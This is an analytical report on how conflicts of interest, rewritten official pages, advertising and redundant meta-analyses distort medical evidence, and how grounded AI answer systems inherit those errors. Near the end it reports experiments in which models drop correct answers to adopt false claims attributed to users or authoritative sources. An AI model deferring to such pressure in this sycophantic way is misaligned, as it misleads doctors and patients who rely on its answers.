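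Disclosures would not fully solve this. Of 53 meta-analyses with no company employee and no declared conflict, a quarter had undeclared ties, according to Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence*. Poor methods may be a more useful warning sign. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, used a scale of 0 to 7 to score the methods of drug comparisons from 2004. The median was 2.5 for the ten with industry support and 6 for the 18 with non-profit or no support. An AI system could score methods without knowing who had paid the authors, if it read the whole paper.

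John Ioannidis, a co-author of the antidepressant study, told Scientific American that drug companies should not fund meta-analyses, although he does not object to their funding other research. Andrea Cipriani, an Oxford psychiatrist with seven papers among those flagged for conflicts, said that condemning every study with industry ties was an oversimplification, and saw non-disclosure as the main problem. Two of Cipriani's seven papers included caveats, well above the rate for manufacturers' employees, but one researcher's papers are weak evidence about conflicted authors in general.

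### Specialty and reputation

Experts also have conflicts of interest that don't involve company payments. A specialist may earn a living from the procedure under review or have built a career on a theory about it. In one survey cited in Norris and colleagues' 2011 review, 42% of guideline authors performed the procedure their guideline covered, and it made up about a third of their clinical work. Some researchers suspect that such interests influence panels more than money does, but the review found no studies of intellectual conflicts in guidelines.

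By 2020 the Cochrane reviewers had found one eligible study of specialty interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77), but with only 12 guidelines, this could be chance. Lima and colleagues note that the recommendation was also associated with how many papers on breast cancer the lead author had recently published. Radiologists also know more about mammograms than most doctors do, so even a real difference might partly reflect their knowledge.

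If panel members' specialty does bias their guidelines, that bias could be harder to avoid than bias from financial ties. A doctor can look for a panel that a given company does not pay. But cardiologists write most heart guidelines in every country, so a second guideline from abroad will probably come from people with the same professional interests.

Financial ties can overlap in a similar way. In another survey in the 2011 review, guideline authors had dealt with an average of 10.5 drug companies each. Someone paid by several competitors has little reason to favour one of their drugs over another, but may still be too ready to recommend a drug over exercise, surgery or waiting. Comparing guidelines might then help a doctor choose between drugs, but not decide whether to use one at all.

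### Can panels do without conflicted experts?

Bindslev and colleagues reject the usual defence of panel members with conflicts of interest, which is that nobody else knows the subject well enough to interpret the evidence. They argue that speaking for a company or sitting on its advisory board serves no academic purpose, so experts can decline. They also say that plenty of experts have no conflicts, and that specialists often have preconceptions about the treatments they study. They would put more methodologists on panels, who are trained to judge evidence and seldom have ties to industry.

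Three of the 13 diabetes guidelines, from NICE, a Saudi health authority and the US state of Wisconsin, had no author with a disclosed financial tie. Such panels are therefore possible, but the NICE document covered a single drug and the Wisconsin panel had five members. A society that wanted a broad guideline from leading specialists might have more trouble finding authors without ties. In the Danish study, the endocrinology guideline had six authors, all with ties. Quality varied considerably both among the diabetes guidelines from panels with many conflicts and among those from panels with none, so removing conflicted authors does not guarantee a good guideline.

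A middle course is to let conflicted experts answer the panel's questions but not draft or vote on related recommendations. In Campsall and colleagues' survey, 36 of the 60 organisations that described their policies had a rule of this kind. It keeps the experts' knowledge available, although they can still influence members who defer to them. Panel members tend to see the influence of industry ties in their colleagues more than in themselves. In one survey, 7% of guideline authors thought their own ties had influenced their conclusions, and 19% thought their colleagues' ties had influenced recommendations.

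### When the owner rewrites the page

The organisation that owns a trusted page can change it without new evidence, whereas a panel with conflicts of interest still has to work from published evidence. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., changed its page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously told readers that studies had shown no link. The new text states that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

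Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told CBS News that the update reflected a commitment to "gold standard science". Medical and autism organisations replied in a joint statement published by the American College of Physicians (2025) that researchers around the world had studied the question for more than 25 years and all concluded that there is no link between vaccines and autism. The new wording was still on the page in July 2026, when a critic quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026). *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

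The sentence is misleading, even though it is hard to call false. A study can show that any effect of vaccines on autism must be very small, but no study can rule out an effect too small to detect, so the same words would apply to any safe product. An AI answer that repeated them with a link to the CDC would pass a faithfulness check and might also pass a strict fact-check.

The CDC's website was also inconsistent. On another page, parents could still read that research showed no relationship between vaccines and autism, according to Patient Care Online (2025). The changed page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. The heading remained because of an agreement, according to a linked notice reported by KFF Health News. Senator Bill Cassidy had said that, before voting to confirm Kennedy, he obtained a promise to keep such statements. A retrieval program that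 cuts pages into passages could easily pick up the heading without the notice, or the new text without the heading, so two systems grounded in the CDC's website could have given opposite answers.

No one appears to have published a comparison of AI answers from before and after the change, so it is unknown whether the answers changed with it. The closest evidence is from October 2026, when researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine (Ross 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and it cited the CDC's advice on when children should get their two doses. That answer evidently did not adopt the new wording. But the test was informal and had no earlier answers for comparison, and the model might have retrieved other pages, compared the CDC's page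 with them, or relied on its training.

Some systems are limited to sources that one institution controls. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". The physician and journalist Céline Gounder says its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she reports asking it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and getting both right and wrong answers. The government controls both the chatbot and the official sources, and a system that uses only those sources has no outside document to check a changed page against.

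When guidelines stopped recommending compression stockings after strokes, systems that refreshed their library quickly would have been the first to drop the mistaken advice. In the CDC case, those systems would have been the first to adopt the worse text, while a system with a year-old copy would have kept the better version. Frequent updates make a system more accurate only if the changes are usually improvements. Developers could keep old versions and flag any reversed conclusion that cites no new studies. That check would have caught the CDC's change without anyone having to decide whether the CDC was still reliable.

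The American Academy of Pediatrics and many other organisations publicly contradicted the new page, so a system that also read their advice would have found a clear disagreement. Political control over one agency does not extend to independent medical societies or other countries' health services, so a second source protects much better against a captured owner than against a bias that all the experts share. It also helped that the change was conspicuous and drew national news coverage. If a publisher quietly softened a warning about one drug, the change might attract no attention, and a doctor would have no reason to look for a second opinion.

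### Commercial interests of AI tools and publishers

The companies that build AI tools have interests too. OpenEvidence carries drug advertising, which raises the concern that it might change its answers to please advertisers, for example by ranking a sponsor's trials higher in its search results. Even if the company never changed its answers, a doctor who reads a neutral comparison of two drugs beside an advertisement for one of them may remember that one better.

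The research on panels cannot show how large either effect is, because an advertiser pays a platform for space while a company that hires an expert pays for advice. It does suggest testing for an effect rather than relying on assurances, since few panel members believe that their own ties influence them. Outside researchers could ask OpenEvidence the same treatment questions before, during and after an advertising campaign, and ask UpToDate and DynaMed, which charge subscriptions, for comparison. If only OpenEvidence's answers shifted towards the advertised drug, advertising would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to know when the advertisements ran and who was shown them, and OpenEvidence would have to provide most of that information.

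An effect of this kind would be unusual among the errors considered so far because it would arise after the guidelines were written. The answers could therefore be biased even if every guideline in the library were correct. The effect would be limited to users of OpenEvidence, but there are hundreds of thousands of them.

Licensing creates a less obvious conflict of interest. AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'* reports an expert's concern that basing answers purely on two groups of journals raises new questions about bias. OpenEvidence now licenses work from other publishers, but the concern applies to any library in which commercial agreements help determine what is available. Scientific American notes that journals tend to prefer new and positive findings to repetitions of earlier work. Licensing a second leading journal with the same preference would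 not offset it.

The same publishers also help decide what the profession hears about these tools. The large study of OpenEvidence's use appeared in *JAMA*, whose publisher licenses content to the company. The journal also printed a cautionary editorial, so the agreement did not prevent criticism. But a publisher that earns licence fees from a tool, or gains readers from its citations, still stands to lose if a study leads doctors to abandon it.

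Ioannidis described a comparable problem with the antidepressant study. According to Scientific American, the team first tried psychiatry journals and got a cold reception, and Ioannidis said that many of the journals' editors had strong ties to industry. This is one side's account, and the editors may have had other reasons. But disclosure forms would not have revealed such ties to readers, because the forms cover authors' interests and journals seldom print their own beside each article. A publisher could disclose some of this by stating, on every study of an AI tool, whether it licenses content to the tool's maker and how the maker pays for it.

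## Redundant reviews and false agreement

Ten systematic reviews by ten different teams can all reach the same wrong conclusion if the trials they share are misleading, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it looks. Some of the reviews may also be redundant, meaning they repeat an earlier review without adding studies, outcomes or better methods.

### How often reviews repeat one another

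*Overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic* (Siontis, Hernandez-Boussard and Ioannidis, 2013) examined 73 meta-analyses of randomised trials of medical interventions, drawn from a random sample of meta-analyses from 2010. For 49 of them (67%), at least one other meta-analysis covered the same topic, usually written by a different team. The study also compared two meta-analyses on each of 20 topics. In 13 pairs (65%), the later one reported no additional outcome.

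A later review with the same outcomes may still add new trials, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that 65% of later reviews were redundant. The estimate also comes from only 20 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. A *BMJ* editorial on the survey, *Systematic reviewers should identify existing reviews as a compulsory first step*, concluded that duplication "does not seem to have been a major problem", because the median was two overlapping meta-analyses per topic.

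Some topics have far more reviews than that. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (Lunny, Pieper and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 57 meta-analyses on whether newer blood thinners prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Looser criteria would have brought the total to over 100. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* appraised 169 reviews of one pain treatment, which passes a mild electric current through the skin. Overlap is also common among network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. *Overlapping network meta-analyses on the same topic* found that 68 of 88 (77%) shared their topic with at least one other.

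In a 2016 essay, *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses*, Ioannidis reported that the yearly output of systematic reviews grew by 2,728% between 1991 and 2014, and that of meta-analyses by 2,635%. *Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses* still quoted these figures in 2026. Ioannidis also estimated that only about 3% of meta-analyses are both decent and clinically useful. This estimate is one author's judgement, and another expert could set a much lower bar for "useful".

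The essay appeared with a reply by Page and Moher (2016), *Mass production of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. They largely agreed with Ioannidis but offered no estimate to compare with the 3%. They had found 682 systematic reviews indexed in one month of 2014, more than 20 a day. Most of these reviews drew conclusions without considering whether their studies were open to bias, and at least a third used statistical methods that leading review organisations discourage. Page and Moher accept that health authorities need evidence summaries, but also blame universities that reward the number of papers, journals that want citations, and companies that use meta-analyses for marketing. They suggest rewarding researchers for openness and quality instead, and replacing repeated reviews with "living" ones that a community of researchers would keep up to date on a public website.

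By 2019, about 2,500 new systematic reviews were appearing in PubMed each month, according to a presentation by Ioannidis (2019). The two monthly counts probably define reviews differently, so they don't give an exact growth rate. Language models can now do much of the searching, data extraction and drafting, which makes it easier to produce another review on a crowded topic. These reviews may be less independent than those by separate human teams, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The same tools could also make it easier to check old reviews or keep a living review current.

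### Twenty-one reviews of one question

Atrial fibrillation often follows heart surgery and lengthens hospital stays. Inflammation seems to contribute to it, and statins reduce inflammation as well as cholesterol. Several small trials therefore tested whether taking a statin around the time of surgery would prevent atrial fibrillation. Siontis and colleagues found 11 meta-analyses of this question, published in less than five years, and by 2016 Ioannidis had counted 21.

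The first of the 11 meta-analyses was inconclusive. The other ten all found a large, significant benefit, and the estimate changed little through 2012. Those that reported a risk ratio found a 43% to 46% lower risk with statins. Three meta-analyses from 2011 and 2012 pooled the same eight trials and reached the same result. None of the 11 included every randomised trial available at the time, and five missed three or more. The three published in 2012 cited only two to four of the eight earlier ones. Siontis and colleagues wondered whether some teams had reused data extracted by earlier reviewers without saying so.

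The trials behind this agreement were small. The Hospitalist's *High-dose statins don't prevent postop AF* describes a pooled analysis of 14 trials with a total of 1,300 patients, in which 17% of those on statins developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 30% of the others. Some of the trials were not blinded, so doctors or patients knew who was taking the drug. European guidelines nevertheless advised doctors to consider statins to prevent atrial fibrillation after surgery (Class IIa, Level B).

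STICS, a trial larger than all 14 combined, then tested the advice. Zheng, Jayaram and colleagues, in *Perioperative Rosuvastatin in Cardiac Surgery*, randomly assigned 1,922 patients to rosuvastatin or a placebo and recorded their heartbeats continuously for five days after surgery. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 21.1% of patients on the statin and 20.5% of those on the placebo, an odds ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.30). Among the reviews that found a benefit, the reported odds ratios were between 0.40 and 0.78, all more favourable than even the lower end of the STICS interval. The drug may also have done harm, since acute kidney injury affected 25% of the statin group and 19% of the placebo group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Statin Therapy in Cardiac Surgery*.

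Islam Elgendy, a University of Florida doctor who had just published a meta-analysis in favour of statins, offered two possible explanations in TCTMD's *STICS* for why the trial did not find the benefit seen in earlier ones. Most of the earlier benefit came from trials of atorvastatin, so rosuvastatin might not have the same effect. STICS also started treatment no more than eight days before surgery, whereas most trials that showed a benefit had started much earlier. Barbara Casadei, the senior investigator, replied that some of the small trials had found a benefit from rosuvastatin too, and that large trials often overturn promising results from small ones.

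STICS alone can't rule out a benefit from a different statin or a longer course. But the meta-analyses all included trials of any statin, so even if Elgendy is right about the drug, the conclusion they shared was too broad. None of the 21 teams could have discovered this without a large trial of rosuvastatin.

### What the reviews say now

Later reviews disagree. *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2017) pooled 18 trials and still found a benefit, though only in patients having bypass surgery. That restriction does not easily explain the STICS result, because 87% of STICS patients had bypass surgery.

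The 2024 Cochrane review *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (Marques Antunes, Nunes-Ferreira and colleagues) found little or no difference. It excluded every trial without a registered protocol or ethics approval. An earlier version included 17 trials. The new one has eight, five of them new to the review, so at most three of the original 17 met the stricter rules.

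| Evidence | Patients | Atrial fibrillation with statins compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| 14 early trials | 1,300 | 17% against 30% |
| STICS | 1,922 | 21.1% against 20.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 18 trials | 3,995 | Risk ratio 0.69 (0.56 to 0.86) |
| Marques Antunes and colleagues, 8 trials | 5,592 | Risk ratio 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |

The Cochrane reviewers rate their evidence on atrial fibrillation as low-certainty, and their confidence interval still includes a moderate benefit. Of the 5,592 patients, 2,406 appear to come from StaRT-CABG, a trial designed to answer a different question. Its patients were already taking statins, and half received extra doses just before surgery, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Statin Recapture Therapy before Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (2023). The extra doses did not reduce major complications. *Statin loading before coronary artery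 bypass grafting*, by Liakopoulos, Kuhn and colleagues, lists Elmar Kuhn and Thorsten Wahlers among the trial's investigators, and both co-wrote the earlier Cochrane review.

Cochrane withdrew that earlier version in 2016, but a reference work for clinicians was still relying on it in July 2026. Skyscape's *Preoperative Statin Therapy* strongly recommends starting a statin before bypass surgery, citing an odds ratio of 0.54 for atrial fibrillation. It labels the Cochrane review as withdrawn but does not mention STICS. The advice may do little harm, because most bypass patients should take a statin long term to protect their arteries. But an AI system that retrieved it would still repeat the claim of a benefit that the largest trial of the question did not find, and might leave out that the review was withdrawn.

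### Measuring how far reviews share studies

To tell whether reviews are independent, one has to look at the studies inside them. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure called the corrected covered area. It starts from a grid with a row for each study and a column for each review, and a tick wherever a review includes a study. With r studies, c reviews and N ticks,

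CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r).

Every study has at least one tick, so subtracting r leaves only the repeats. The denominator is the number of repeats there would be if every review included every study. The result is 0 if no two reviews share a study and 1 if all the reviews include the same studies. For two reviews, it equals the Jaccard index.

If five reviews each include 8 of the same 10 trials, the citation matrix has 40 ticks and the corrected covered area (CCA) is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. Pieper and colleagues call a CCA of up to 0.05 slight overlap and one above 0.15 very high overlap.

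| Reviews | Studies (r) | Ticks (N) | Reviews (c) | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews with five different studies each | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Five reviews, each with 8 of the same 10 trials | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.75 |
| The three statin reviews with the same eight trials | 8 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Three reviews of the same five studies, plus one with 50 others | 55 | 65 | 4 | 0.06 |

In the last row, an example from Pieper and colleagues, the CCA of 0.06 counts as moderate overlap at most, even though three of the four reviews contain identical evidence. Lunny and colleagues therefore suggest calculating it for each pair of reviews and for each outcome as well. The CCA also gives every study equal weight, so a trial of 57 patients counts as much as one of 2,406.

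Pieper and colleagues found a median corrected covered area (CCA), which measures how much reviews overlap in the studies they include, of 0.04 across 60 overviews (reviews of reviews). By that measure, the reviews on a typical topic mostly include different studies, which is evidence against the premise that further syntheses add nothing. But overviews often cover broad subjects, where reviews differ because they ask different questions. The highest CCA was 0.70, and 28 of the 60 overviews did not mention overlap.

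Ignoring overlap between reviews makes evidence look more precise than it is. Suppose the early statin trials were treated as a single trial, with their 1,300 patients split evenly between the two groups. The 13-point reduction in atrial fibrillation would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 18 points. Pooling five reviews of those trials as though each had its own patients would narrow the interval to about 11 to 15 points, even though no patients had been added. *Repurposing landscape of N-acetylcysteine* (2026) makes the same point about three reviews of the same ten studies, which give the impression of more evidence without adding any.

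STICS suggests that the true reduction was close to zero, which is outside both intervals. Counting each trial once would have removed the false precision but not the flaws in the trials. Two reviews that share no trials (a CCA of 0) could also be wrong together if the trials in both were small and unblinded or came from companies with the same interest in the result.

### When syntheses disagree

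Reviews of the same treatments sometimes reach very different conclusions. In the 2016 essay, Ioannidis reported that meta-analyses by experts had ranked the antidepressant paroxetine anywhere from first to tenth out of 12 drugs. If one doctor's AI system relied on the most favourable ranking and a colleague's relied on the least favourable, the two doctors would get opposite advice about paroxetine, and neither would know that experts disagree. Many antidepressant meta-analyses also have authors with ties to the manufacturers, so the choice of synthesis could favour one company.

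The disagreement may be smaller than it appears from the rankings. If all 12 drugs worked equally well, their order would be mostly chance. In four independent random rankings, a drug's best and worst positions would differ by about seven places on average, not far below the nine places between first and tenth. The most accurate answer might then be that the drugs are similarly effective and the choice should depend on side effects. A doctor would need to compare several rankings to reach that answer.

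Even reviewers who ask the same question make different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. *PROTOCOL* (Karunananthan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), a plan for a review of when and how to replicate reviews, cites a comparison of 40 pairs of reviews matched on treatments and outcomes, in which more than a third of the pairs had discrepant results. Some reviewers also make mistakes. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* reports that Milton Packer examined 14 meta-analyses and found numerous errors in how their authors had extracted and analysed data from the original trials.

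A second review can reveal that a review team missed a trial, copied a number wrongly or made an unusual choice, but it is much less likely to reveal that the trials themselves are wrong. The premise that further syntheses don't provide independent checks is therefore right about errors in the underlying evidence, but too strong about reviewers' errors.

### When a second review is worth having

Karunananthan and colleagues give child deworming as a case where replicating a review was justified. The World Health Organization, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation had all supported regular deworming of children in areas where worms are common. A Cochrane review then found no important effect on key outcomes, and many experts disputed the result. A separate team working with the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy, did a second review and confirmed the findings.

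The second review was useful because critics doubted the first team's methods and choices. If those had produced the result, an independent team might well have found a different one. The teams' agreement made that explanation less likely, even if they relied on many of the same trials. By contrast, nobody seems to have commissioned the ninth or tenth statin review to settle a specific doubt about the eighth.

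The protocol distinguishes replication from updating. Replicating a review means checking it for errors, for example by reanalysing the same studies, while updating it means adding new studies without rechecking the old work. A team can do both at once. Updating the statin reviews after 2014 would have added STICS, whereas replicating them without new trials would have confirmed the benefit again.

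Siontis and colleagues doubt that any replication of a review can be fully independent, because the trial results are already public and a second team can look at them before choosing its methods. They also worry that some teams make odd choices just to seem different enough to publish. Disagreement between two reviews can then be as uninformative as agreement, since it may arise only because one team wanted to seem novel.

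### Consequences for AI systems

A system that treats each review as independent evidence will overstate its certainty. Ten of the first 11 statin meta-analyses favoured the drug. A retrieval program that collected them along with the 2024 Cochrane review would find ten of the 12 reviews supporting a benefit that is now in serious doubt. Selecting passages by similarity to the question makes this worse, because reviews of the same trials use similar wording and are likely to rank near the top together.

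Counting distinct trials and patients would be safer. A system could build the grid of studies and reviews, then tell the doctor that five reviews that agree draw on a total of ten trials and 1,300 patients. It would need each review's full list of included studies, which abstracts rarely provide. Pieper and colleagues had to drop 24 of 73 overviews because they could not obtain enough of the reviews or identify the studies in them.

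Redundancy is also a reason to curate. A system with access to all 57 meta-analyses on blood thinners may answer from an outdated or careless one, whereas an editor can choose the best. Overviews of reviews don't solve the problem, because they are multiplying too. Lunny and colleagues cite a count of 1,218 published between 2000 and 2020, nearly three-quarters of them in the last five years of that period. Lunny, Reid and colleagues (2022) classified the overlap between overviews in *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'*.

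Lunny and colleagues use three imaginary reviews of the same treatment to show how choosing one review can exclude relevant trials. The review with the most trials is old and leaves out four recent trials, while the best-quality review and the newest each leave out six. In the only study they found that tested different selection rules, choosing the Cochrane review preserved more outcome data than choosing the newest or the best-quality non-Cochrane review. But an editor who always chose Cochrane would still have been wrong about statins for several years.

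How much independence an editor loses by keeping only the best review depends on the topic. When reviews include nearly the same trials and agree, as the early statin reviews did, the editor loses little except a check on reviewers' errors. When they disagree, as the antidepressant rankings do, a system should keep several and report the range. A living review of statins, of the kind Page and Moher propose, would probably have given the same wrong answer as the others until the STICS results came out in 2014. Its editors could then have corrected it once for every system that used it, whereas the superseded reviews are still in PubMed, where any system can retrieve them.

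## Whether models pass on, correct or add to errors in their sources

A model that reads a mistaken guideline can repeat the mistake, correct it using what it learned in training, or add a mistake of its own. The case against shared syntheses assumes that models usually repeat the guideline's mistake. The pass-on rate, t, is how often they do. Many evaluations of grounded systems cannot measure t because they treat the guideline as the right answer.

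### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if its source documents support it and correct if it is true. In early 2009, a system that advised against compression stockings after a stroke would have been correct but unfaithful to most national guidelines. A perfectly faithful system repeats every error in its source, so its pass-on rate is 100%.

Suppose examiners take their answer key from the guideline. A system then loses marks whenever it disagrees with the guideline, even if the guideline is wrong. As before, s is the source error rate and e is a system's error rate when the source is right. If a system misled by its source always gives the source's own wrong answer, the test records an error rate of

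(1−s)e + s(1−t),

while the true error rate is (1−s)e + st. The table uses the earlier values of s = 5% and e = 2%.

| Pass-on rate (t) | Error rate on the test | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

On this test, the system that repeats every mistake in the guideline gets the best score, so a developer who used the test to choose between models would pick the least accurate one.

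Other tests leave out the questions that could expose a bad guideline. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from doctors' advice in online medical communities. It excludes any case in which the advice contradicted evidence retrieved by software from guidelines, papers and reference works. That removes a lot of bad advice, but it would probably also remove cases in which a doctor was right to depart from a guideline.

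### The NICE system

Lewis and colleagues told the models in their NICE system to use only the guideline passages in the prompt, and to say so if none was relevant. They then used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether the passages supported each claim in the answers. With retrieval, o4-mini scored 99.5%, which looks especially high beside its score with no documents. Claude Sonnet 4 may offer a fairer comparison, because the team also tested it with a web search limited to NICE's site. It scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% with the web search and 99.1% with the retrieval system.

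Some of the missing 0.5% came from grading error by the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. In o4-mini's lowest-scoring answer, the judge misread the indentation in a guideline on thyroid tests and marked down a correct claim.

Seven NHS clinicians also graded answers to the same 70 questions. They gave o4-mini 96.6% for accuracy and GPT-4.1 98.7%. On average, each clinician judged 3.0 of o4-mini's answers unsafe and 1.0 of GPT-4.1's. The study's abstract describes this as a 67% reduction in unsafe responses, but both models used retrieval, so the reduction comes from changing the model. The clinicians graded no answers written without retrieval, so the effect of retrieval on safety is unknown.

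Most of the unsafe answers omitted something, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness score can't detect an omission, because the text supports every remaining sentence. That is how o4-mini could be 99.5% faithful and still give an unsafe answer about 4% of the time.

The questions and model answers came from NICE's guidelines, so neither the faithfulness score nor the clinicians' grades could have revealed a mistake in those guidelines. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that if a guideline contains an error, the system will "faithfully present that incorrect information to the ...".

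### Checking answers against cardiology guidelines

Developers can also let a model answer from memory and then check the answer against the guideline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tests this on 160 questions about four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer without documents. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into single claims and compared each claim with the five most similar guideline passages. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, and the cycle could repeat up to three times.

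The researchers compared four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on its first pass, and a practising internist confirmed which were genuine errors.

| Retrieval design | Claims refuted | Genuine errors among them | Runs that ended with no refuted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables and passages | 141 | 44.7% | 86.0% |
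| Single recommendations and table rows | 154 | 46.8% | 89.5% |
| The same, from the relevant guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| The same, from the relevant section only | 154 | 50.6% | 95.1% |

Narrowing the search to the right section helped, but about half the refuted claims were still false alarms. Of the 606 refuted claims, 284 were genuine errors, 235 were correct claims that the checker had misjudged, 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

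False alarms from the checker do damage because GPT-5.4, the rewriting model, acts on them. It may replace a correct claim with a wrong one or weaken it until the checker stops objecting. At least 85% of runs converged, meaning that the checker had no more objections, but this only shows that the two models had stopped disagreeing. The final answers still contained 49 known errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%).

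Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors in claims the checker had flagged. The internist also reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). Even the low end of that interval is nearly twice the 49 known errors, so the true share of faulty answers is probably well above 1.7%.

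This design has a further drawback if the guideline is wrong. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes a correct claim based on a new trial that the guideline panel had not seen. The checker would refute the claim, and GPT-5.4 would rewrite it to match the guideline. Checking answers this way removes many of the model's own errors but makes the model more likely to pass on errors in the guideline.

A second checker didn't eliminate the false alarms. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages as GPT-4.1-mini, it also refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims that the smaller model had misjudged. Both models come from OpenAI, so checkers from different companies might share fewer errors, but they would still be reading the same five passages.

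### When a recommendation changes

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models update outdated recommendations when given the new guideline. They used GPT-5 to identify 1,709 changes to recommendations in 308 guideline updates. They then gave 14 models each old recommendation with supporting text from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the change.

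| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (trained for medicine) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, almost always detected that the advice had changed, yet 8.4% of its answers were clinically wrong when the prompt included the new evidence.

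The researchers examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It kept superseded advice in 5.9% of answers and combined incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Old advice persisted in 10.7% of answers when the update changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it added a recommendation. A doctor would have trouble noticing that the strength or certainty was out of date, because the drug and the patient are the same.

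An instruction to put the new evidence first reduced these two errors to 4.3% and 2.7%. It hardly affected the share of answers that included the whole change, which rose from 58.5% to 59.3%. So models leave out parts of a change for some reason other than favoring the old text.

Not every omission matters to a patient. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect as well. Some omissions may also be due to the test, which gave the models supporting text from the new guideline but not the new recommendation itself. That text may have lacked some of the details GPT-5 checked for. A working product would often retrieve the recommendation, which should make its task easier.

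Retrieval therefore reduces the problem of outdated knowledge but doesn't solve it. In the test by Yan and colleagues, 84% of 38 models did worse on cases that arose after their training data ended, and retrieval recovered much of the loss. Zeng and colleagues supplied the right text, so their error rates don't include retrieval failures. If a product's library holds both the old and current versions of a guideline, the product has to retrieve the current one as well as apply it. Deleting the old version would help, though the model may still use what it learned from that version in training.

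### Experiments with wrong information

The most direct way to estimate how often models pass on errors is to give them false information and count how many correct answers they change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took general multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing the most tempting wrong option. They kept the sentence the same but varied its supposed source, which was the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

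The models followed the false claim more often when the source seemed more authoritative and when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trusted source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. A mistake in an official guideline is therefore among the errors models are most likely to repeat.

In a second experiment, Opus 5 adopted a trustworthy source's position 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. In half the questions, the source was right and the model had started with a wrong answer, so these figures don't directly measure how often the models passed on errors. If both halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the false claims, even if it accepted every true one, and Opus 5 can have adopted at most 54%.

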